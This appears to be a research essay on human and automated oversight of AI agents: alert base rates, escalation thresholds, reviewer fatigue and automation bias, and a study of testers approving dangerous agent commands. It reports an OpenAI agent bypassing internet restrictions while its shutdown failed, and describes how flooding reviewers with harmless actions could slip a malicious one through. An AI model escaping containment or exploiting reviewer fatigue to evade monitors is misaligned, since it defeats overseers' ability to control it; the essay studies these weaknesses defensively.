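According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news report based on OpenAI's timeline, the agent got its first outside reply at 09:50. The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34. If the page went out with the alert, the pause was due by 10:32, so it came about two hours late.

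Detection had improved greatly since July, at least in this case, and a person responded within three minutes. But an automatic shutdown that should then have ended the run failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Perhaps someone saw that the run was still going and assumed it was allowed to.

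The agent did little damage, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The result is still discouraging because conditions favoured the responders. The alert was correct and had the highest priority, and someone saw it almost at once. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI's later review found similar earlier attempts, some of which its security systems had failed to detect properly. A single fast alert is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring is reliable.

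OpenAI was more cautious about restarting than it had been in July. It stopped the affected run for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further tests. The repairs that Business Standard lists all concern the network, including two independent layers of blocking and tighter limits on the type of traffic the agent had used. None deals with the failed shutdown or the confusion that followed. OpenAI could easily add two details to each severe alert: whether the run has actually stopped, and who must stop it if it has not.

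## How many alerts should be sent to a person?

The alerts that OpenAI's staff misjudged in June and July 2026 were about real problems, but most alerts are false alarms because harm is so rare. A person who receives every alert spends nearly the whole day on false alarms, but if too few alerts are sent to a person, a harmful action may run without human review.

### Why most alerts are false

Software that watches computers for break-ins had this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. The fallacy is to ignore how common something is (its base rate) when interpreting a positive test result.

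The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), works through an example. A small site produces 1,000,000 log records a day, which Axelsson groups into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms. If the software wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real even if the software catches every intrusion. The false alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000 before two thirds of alarms are real. At that rate, 58% of alarms are real even if the software catches only 70% of intrusions, so the catch rate affects the share of real alarms much less than the false alarm rate does.

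When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Axelsson relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a developer's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%. Reviewing the alerts at 10 minutes each takes about 168 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows show lower false alarm rates with the same catch rate.

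| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 21 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 2.3 |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 0.4 |

With a perfect catch rate, the monitor in the first row would raise 10 true alerts instead of 9, and precision would increase only from 0.9% to 1%.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% can create more alerts than a small team can review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an escalation policy stated as a percentage is not usable without the number of cases that people can expect to receive. That number also grows with use. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more harmless log data without a matching rise in intrusions, and the same could happen as companies run more agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written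 for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its failures of concern.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether an alert is worth reviewing depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be, how often the reviewer would stop it, and how much time and effort the review takes. Alerts with low precision can therefore still be worth reviewing, just as it can be worth checking for a fire when a smoke detector goes off, even if most of its alarms are false.

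Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the loss if it goes ahead, r the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of a review. If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is p × H. A reviewer lets a harmful action through with probability 1 − r, so with a review the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × H, plus the cost c. The review is worthwhile when it saves more than it costs:

p × r × H > c

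Dividing both sides by r × H gives the lowest chance of harm at which an alert should go to a person, c / (r × H). If a harmful action would cost $100,000 and a review costs $10, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions should see any alert with a chance of harm above about one in 9,000. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, a rate that researchers have measured in people judging agents' actions, the threshold rises to about one in 1,360. A less reliable reviewer should get fewer alerts because each review prevents less harm.

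By this rule, the 21 reviewers in the example are well worth their cost. The average alert has about a 0.009 chance of harm, which is 80 times the first threshold and 12 times the second. Reviewing all 1,009 alerts costs about $10,000 a day and prevents an expected $810,000 of losses if reviewers catch 90% of the harmful sessions, or about $122,000 if they catch 13.6%. About one in a million of the sessions that the monitor did not flag is harmful, so reviewing those at random would cost far more than it saved.

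The rule compares review only with letting the action run. A system can also block an action without asking anyone, which makes sense when harm is likely enough. Suppose that blocking a harmless action costs $1,000 in lost work, and that reviewers never stop harmless actions by mistake. Automatic blocking then becomes cheaper than review once the chance of harm exceeds about 9% with the 90% reviewer, or about 1.1% with the 13.6% reviewer. A worse reviewer therefore narrows the range of risk in which review is worthwhile, because the lower limit rises and the upper limit falls.

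These calculations assume that r is fixed, so the thousandth alert of the day gets the same scrutiny as the first. If attention falls as alerts pile up, each extra alert also makes the reviewer worse at judging later ones.

### When more review catches less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this second cost. The simulation used 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. An AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer whose reliability followed this formula:

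r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has already been asked about, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until ℓ exceeds C. Each further review then lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, the catch rate falls to 50% when ℓ is 50 and to 20% when ℓ is 65.

Turan then varied the threshold, which changed the share of actions sent to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the system never escalated it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more actions reduced the first kind of miss and increased the second.

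| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer, and 42% of dangerous actions still got through. When all 125 were sent, 57% of dangerous actions got through, an increase of about 12 actions.

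Even the best policy, which escalated 64% of actions, gave the reviewer more than three times as many as they could judge reliably. It performed best because two thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous, so a tired reviewer who caught one in five was better than no review. Escalating 64% would be absurd where one session in 100,000 is harmful. Even there, though, protection might rise with the share of actions escalated and then fall.

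The order of review also matters. In Turan's model, extra escalations do harm only because some of them reach the reviewer before dangerous actions do. If the reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, adding low-scoring ones to the end of the list would do no harm. A team reviewing alerts about finished sessions can sort them this way, but a user answering permission prompts has to take them in the order the agent produces them.

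An attacker could exploit the same decline by surrounding one malicious action with many harmless ones. When Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25, a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that escalated 26% of routine actions stopped it every time until there were about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, both policies failed about 80% of the time, so escalating less only delays failure. The idea dates back to at least 1948, when a work cited by Axelsson advised that intruders do best while staff are used to false alarms. A defender can at least treat a sudden surge in prompts as suspicious in itself.

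The simulation assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer under both policies. In practice, a policy that escalates fewer routine actions may also fail to escalate a well-disguised malicious one, in which case the attacker would not need to rely on reviewer fatigue.

Turan acknowledges that the numbers prove little, because the fall in protection follows directly from a fatigue curve that was assumed, not measured in people. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would catch the most. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is too optimistic, and it doesn't let the reviewer recover by taking a break.

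The labels are uncertain too. One author chose mostly hard cases and assigned the labels. Turan used three AI personas in place of human raters to check how much people might disagree. The personas agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. These results give some evidence of how the prompts changed the model's answers, but little evidence of how often human reviewers would disagree.

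### Reviewers with limited time

Turan draws the underlying ideas from research on when a machine should hand a decision to a person. In the simplest method, which dates back to Chow's work in 1970, a classifier declines to answer when it is too unsure, regardless of whether the person would do any better. A newer approach, learning to defer, also estimates how likely the person is to be right. Most of this research assumes that the person is equally accurate all day and has unlimited time.

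*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that limits how many cases each analyst receives. Without such limits, a system would send every case to the best analyst, however long the queue became. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a particular case correctly, then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible within those limits. It also allows missed fraud to cost more than a false alarm. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

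Alves and colleagues also warn against training an AI model to do well only on the cases it won't pass to people. Such a model performs worst on the cases meant for people, which it would have to decide if no one were available. An agent monitor that relied on reviewers for its hardest alerts would have the same weakness when no reviewers were on duty, such as overnight.

DeCCaF limits how many cases each analyst gets but assumes that their accuracy does not change as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system in which the simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as they tire. Before each decision, FALCON takes into account the case and how many cases the person has already handled, so it can save the person for later cases or stop asking them once they are too tired.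 On one set of images, the person's accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100% and could fall to between 40% and 50%. FALCON was more accurate than older methods on four sets of images, at every division of work between person and machine that was tested.

This supports taking workload into account, but only for a reviewer who behaves like the simulated one. The error rate of FALCON's simulated reviewer depends only on workload, so the reviewer is as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one. Someone reviewing agent actions would presumably find a carefully disguised attack harder to judge than an obvious one, even when fresh. Neither team tested its method on agent alerts, or on real people whose attention could wander.

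Still, a limit on workload makes it important to choose the right alerts. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has five reviewers instead of 21. They can review 240 of the 1,009 alerts a day. If they picked alerts at random, they would see about two of the nine harmful sessions. If a monitor ranked the alerts perfectly, they would see all nine first.

### How much review a reliability target takes

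An organisation can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how much review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI agents that answered 750 questions about patients' medical records. One question, for example, asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated how confident it was. The system accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician, so its overall reliability was

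(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

The researchers set each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the test showed, with 95% confidence, that the combined system met the target.

On their own, the agent built on GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of answers right and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, the GPT-5.4 agent had to send 39.2% of its answers to a clinician, compared with 29.6% for the Sonnet 5 agent, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. The published figures imply that about 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers accepted without review were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 passed on more of its doubtful cases. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could need a third more review.

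No clinician reviewed these answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, so review could not raise overall reliability above 90%. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. The assumption also affects which agents meet the 76% target. The Sonnet 5 agent would still meet it if clinicians were right only 68% of the time, but the GPT-5.4 agent would need them to be right about 81% of the time.

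These percentages can't be used to set the review rate for agent alerts. The medical agents were wrong in roughly a quarter of cases or more, whereas harmful sessions may be one in 100,000. We can learn little about something that rare from 375 test cases. An agent's stated confidence is also a poor guide if the agent is acting on an attacker's instructions, since it can claim to be certain. The quality of a monitor's ranking deserves its own test, because two monitors with the same overall accuracy can leave reviewers with very different amounts of work.

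### What a higher threshold hides

Raising the score at which the monitor sends an alert reduces the workload, but as Axelsson points out, it lowers the catch rate as well as the false alarm rate. Reviewers don't see the alerts that are no longer sent, so a monitor that has become worse at finding harm can look as if it has improved.

Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 60%. Two or three reviewers can now do the work of 21, but they see only six of the ten harmful sessions instead of nine. If they catch 90% of those, they stop 5.4 harmful sessions a day. That is more than the 4.5 they would stop under the old threshold if fatigue had cut their catch rate to 50%, but fewer than the 6.3 they would stop if they were still catching 70%. In this example, the reviewers' catch rate has to rise by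 half to make up for the additional sessions the monitor misses. Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agent actions, so a company would have to find out from its own reviewers whether a higher threshold helps.

Counting harmful sessions also treats them as equally bad. An alert with a 50% chance of a $500 loss has an expected loss of $250, while one with a 0.5% chance of a $10 million loss has an expected loss of $50,000. A threshold based on probability alone could send the first to a person and discard the second. The escalation rule avoids this because it multiplies probability by loss, and a team with limited time should rank alerts the same way. READY also allows an organisation to set a separate limit on severe failures, in addition to its overall reliability target.

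Ranking alerts by expected loss depends on estimates of severity and probability, and either may be wrong in the cases that matter. OpenAI gave a low severity grade to the kill command that timed out, and Axelsson describes tests in which intrusion detectors caught a much smaller share of attacks that were new to them. A new kind of severe attack might therefore get a low score, and raising the threshold would hide it. This is another reason to require advance approval for actions that nobody can undo, whatever their score, but the list of those actions has to stay short because too many approval requests would wear out the reviewer.

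Random checks of sessions below the threshold are a poor way to find what the monitor misses when harm is rare. In the first example, one of roughly 999,000 unflagged sessions is harmful, so a team that read 100 of them a day would expect to find one about every 27 years. Checking sessions that scored just below the threshold works better, but it would still miss an attack that the monitor scored as entirely normal.

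Another option is to wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting could spare reviewers many isolated false alarms about an agent that is only reading files. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

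## Why do careful people miss warnings or accept wrong advice?

The simulated reviewer in Turan's model got worse only because of the number of actions it had already reviewed. Real people miss things for several reasons, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s in radar operators, radiologists, doctors and office workers. People may overlook a danger because their attention fails or they don't expect one. They may also rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. Hardly any of this research involved AI agents, so its relevance here depends on how closely each task studied resembles reviewing an alert.

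### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more submarines as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why, using a test that Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a blank white surface, one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip, so about one movement in 100 was a signal.

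*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about the crews of armoured vehicles, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes. Turan's curve, by contrast, shows no decline at first.

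Mackworth's participants recovered fully if they took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour. A phone call after an hour, urging them to try harder, also sharply improved their performance. Telling them beforehand to be on high alert at a certain point made no difference.

People can miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Let H be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops and F the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. Then

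sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Higher sensitivity means better discrimination, and a higher criterion means that the reviewer wants more evidence before stopping anything. Each row below shows a hypothetical reviewer.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | d′ | c |
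|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| More reluctant | 70% | 2% | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Less able to discriminate | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

Misses triple in both of the lower rows, but the reluctant reviewer can still catch the harmful actions and might do so if their expectations changed.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement occurs because people become less sensitive to signals or more reluctant to report them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the dispute. The largest analysis it describes, by See and colleagues in 1995, covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that participants in many modern tasks make almost no false reports. Since that number can't fall any further, a participant who becomes more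 reluctant to report will look less sensitive. Thomson's team asked people to pick out four-legged animals from a series of words, and gave one group other animals as tempting wrong answers. When the team analysed only the animal words, people had become more reluctant but no less sensitive.

Other recent analyses point to lapses, periods when the person stops responding altogether. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in detection one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause remains unsettled.

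The vigilance decrement applies most directly to someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past for hours, and less well to someone who reviews a queue of alerts. Most vigilance experiments use brief signals, and in 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. A permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. Complexity also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. When participants watched between 6 and 36 sources at once, they showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance fell from the first signal. Reading a long log is also far less monotonous than watching a pointer, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far findings from dull laboratory tasks extend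 to office work.

### Looking for something rare

People miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect should carry over to alert queues better than the vigilance decrement does, because the images, like queued alerts, stay in view.

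Experts at work also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Each of these test cases was read by one of 14 radiologists, and 30% of the cancers were missed. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of them later read all 100 test cases in a single session, so half the mammograms showed cancer, and they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists.

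The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the second, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have reduced their motivation, which would have made the measured effect smaller. The study could not change only the frequency of cancer, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half their real patients had it.

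When targets are rare, people seem to become more reluctant to report them rather than less able to detect them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for deciding that one was present (the criterion) shifted by 1.80 standard deviations towards "nothing there", while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may reflect a bias towards publishing striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

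Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. The two explanations are hard to separate because people report nothing both when they have stopped paying attention and when they have become very reluctant to report a target.

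The monitor's precision determines how rare harmful cases are among the alerts a reviewer reads. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gave a precision of 0.9%, close to the share of targets in Wolfe's experiment when they were rare. A false alarm rate of 0.001% gave 47%, close to the share when targets were common. If reviewers missed harmful sessions at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed targets, they would catch about 6.3 of the nine true alerts in the first case and 8.4 in the second. These figures are not a forecast, but they suggest that better precision may improve reviewers' judgement as well as save them time.

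The effect extends beyond images to email. In an experiment simulating clerical work, each participant handled 300 emails, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common.

According to Caruso and colleagues, searchers who were told after every trial whether they were right became more reluctant to report a find than those who got no feedback, by nearly one further standard deviation. Most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of coding agents get similar feedback, because after nearly every approval nothing visibly goes wrong.

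The effect can reverse in a related task when people get no feedback. When people sort items into categories one at a time and one category becomes rare, they may start to put borderline items into it. Searching a long log for one bad command resembles visual search, while deciding whether a single action counts as "destructive" is sorting. An analyst who works alone and never hears how cases turned out might therefore become too strict.

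### Seeing the same warning again

People also stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. A habituated person may barely take in the warning, whereas someone who misses a rare target has examined the image and decided that it is harmless.

*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain scans and eye tracking with a field experiment in which people received permission warnings over three weeks. Participants followed the warnings substantially less often as time went on, but the decline was slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), people followed the changing warnings "20 percent more of the time".

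Rest may help less with warnings than it did in Mackworth's test. In an experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings dropped over a working week and recovered only partly between days.

Harmless messages can make people more likely to miss warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* presents three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications spreads to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell them apart. Making warnings look different or require a different action reduced the spread. If a coding agent uses the same box to ask whether it may list a folder and whether it may delete a database, users could learn to ignore the box before the second question appears.

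This research on security warnings is the closest match to permission prompts, since both involve short requests that interrupt someone who wants to do something else. One important difference is that a standard security warning has the same text every time, whereas each agent prompt contains a new command. Users may therefore stop noticing the fixed text around the command but still read the command, or they may ignore both. To find out, an experiment would have to test whether users recognize the command itself.

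### When ignoring an alert is right

Hospitals have long dealt with too many alerts. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn of an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous combination. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many people would take these rates as proof of alert fatigue.

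Overriding an alert can be the correct decision. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 52.6% of them. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts.

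Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Most of the allergy alerts wasted clinicians' time, while most of the kidney alerts gave good advice that clinicians ignored. The override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

Claude Code's users approve a very high share of permission prompts, but we can't tell from the approval rate whether they are tired, careless or right. If one requested action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. To find out how well users review, someone has to know which actions were dangerous and count how many of them users refused.

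There is better evidence that the number of alerts matters. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit, and it also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. Acceptance of a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, so the clinicians were not simply growing tired of alerts. The study was observational, and a visit with many reminders may involve a complicated patient for whom more of them are wrong or can wait. Even so, it suggests that a company should track how many alerts arrive at once and how many repeat earlier ones, as well as the daily total.

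Security operations centres have a similar problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The practitioners said most of the alarms they had to check were "benign triggers", where the software had correctly detected something unusual with a legitimate explanation, such as a port scan by the company's own testers. A more sensitive detector would not help, because the analyst has to know what the organisation is doing to dismiss such an alarm. The finding applies well to agents, whose legitimate work often includes deleting files, using credentials and probing systems. OpenAI's on-call staff may have taken the June alert for a benign trigger. However, the interviews describe what analysts experience and don't measure how many real attacks they miss.

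### Trusting the machine's silence and its advice

Besides failing to respond to a warning, people can rely too much on the system that is supposed to produce it. Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where the person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, and errors of commission, where the person follows the system's wrong advice.

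In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often people miss events and how often they follow wrong advice. Eighty students carried out a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The instruments were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the computer recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

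Experience only partly protects professionals from wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 80% and 20%.

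*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, reports that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. This matches the situation of someone who delegates work to an agent in order to do something else. Experts become complacent as well as beginners, and neither practice nor simple instructions reliably prevent it.

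Errors of omission should carry over to any system in which people see only what a monitor flags. If the monitor raises no alert, users may stop checking the work themselves, leaving no one to catch the harm it misses. Errors of commission should carry over wherever the reviewer reads a verdict along with the evidence. An analyst who sees "low severity" at the top of an alert has an answer before examining the log. A wrong verdict may lead a reviewer to dismiss a real problem or to stop harmless work.

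Reviewers learn to disbelieve a monitor that raises too many false alarms, as Axelsson's plant operators did. Better precision reduces that problem, but reviewers may stop checking a monitor that is nearly always right. A company that improves its monitor should therefore test again how people perform when the monitor is wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make overreliance especially likely. Users have to follow plans, tool calls and results that appear faster than anyone can review them, and they get less practice at the underlying work as the agent does more of it. The authors also point to anchoring, people's tendency to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before making their own. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.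 The argument about lost practice is plausible for agents, but researchers would have to follow users over months or years to test it.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

Human review is meant to let a person and a machine correct each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

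People and the AI system together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is bad. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, as a reviewer does when allowing or stopping an action.

These experiments give reason not to assume that a reviewer always adds protection, but they don't settle whether to have one. They date from 2020 to mid-2023 and typically measured average accuracy on tasks where nobody was trying to fool the AI system. Agent review has to deal with rare and very damaging failures, including deliberate attacks. A person who is worse than the monitor on average could still be worth having if they catch a few disasters that it misses, but they could also do harm by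 overruling correct alerts. Average accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't measure either effect, so a company would need to look separately at the cases where the monitor and the reviewer disagree.

### When explanations help

Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations to an AI's verdicts did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Individual experiments show why the average effect might be close to zero.

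In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that a fluent explanation can persuade people without helping them check the answer.

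In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people across five studies solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to do so. The researchers treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain.

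This should carry over to agents, but anyone can check a maze's solution from the picture, whereas a command's effects may depend on files and systems the reviewer cannot see. The explanation then has to include that missing evidence. Grigorev could only believe or doubt his agent's reason for running the destroy command. A list from Terraform itself of everything the command was about to delete would have included his live database. He could have compared that list with what he meant to delete without understanding how the state file had changed.

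## How often do people catch a dangerous agent action?

Few researchers have measured how often people stop a harmful action by an AI agent. The largest experiment produced the 13.6% catch rate used earlier to calculate when an alert is worth reviewing. Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, in the post announcing that auto mode, its automated reviewer, would become the default in Claude Code.

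In an Anthropic coding study, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (about 14%) refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers, hired through a research vendor, knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with the command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

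Auto mode checked the same commands and blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

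Testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed, although one argument for using both a person and an automated reviewer is that each might catch what the other misses. Testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If a command could run only when both approved it, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Some commands may look harmless to both testers and auto mode. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones could account for most of the 116 that auto mode allowed.

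### Did the testers get tired?

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Turan's simulation lacked a measured fatigue curve, and these two figures are the closest thing to one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, still lists declining scrutiny over a session as a hypothesis for others to test.

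Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random. If it was not, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others from the start. For example, someone who approves every prompt immediately gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them. Even if the position was random, only testers with long sessions could have seen the command after 50 prompts. Part of the decline could therefore reflect differences between the testers. Anthropic also does not say how many testers were in each group, so the precision of the 5% is unknown.

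Fatigue explains few of the misses, even if it explains the whole decline. If every tester had refused dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. The testers may not have been fresh when they started, because anyone who uses a coding agent every day may already habitually approve its prompts. But for people like these testers, sending fewer prompts per session would probably not prevent most of the misses.

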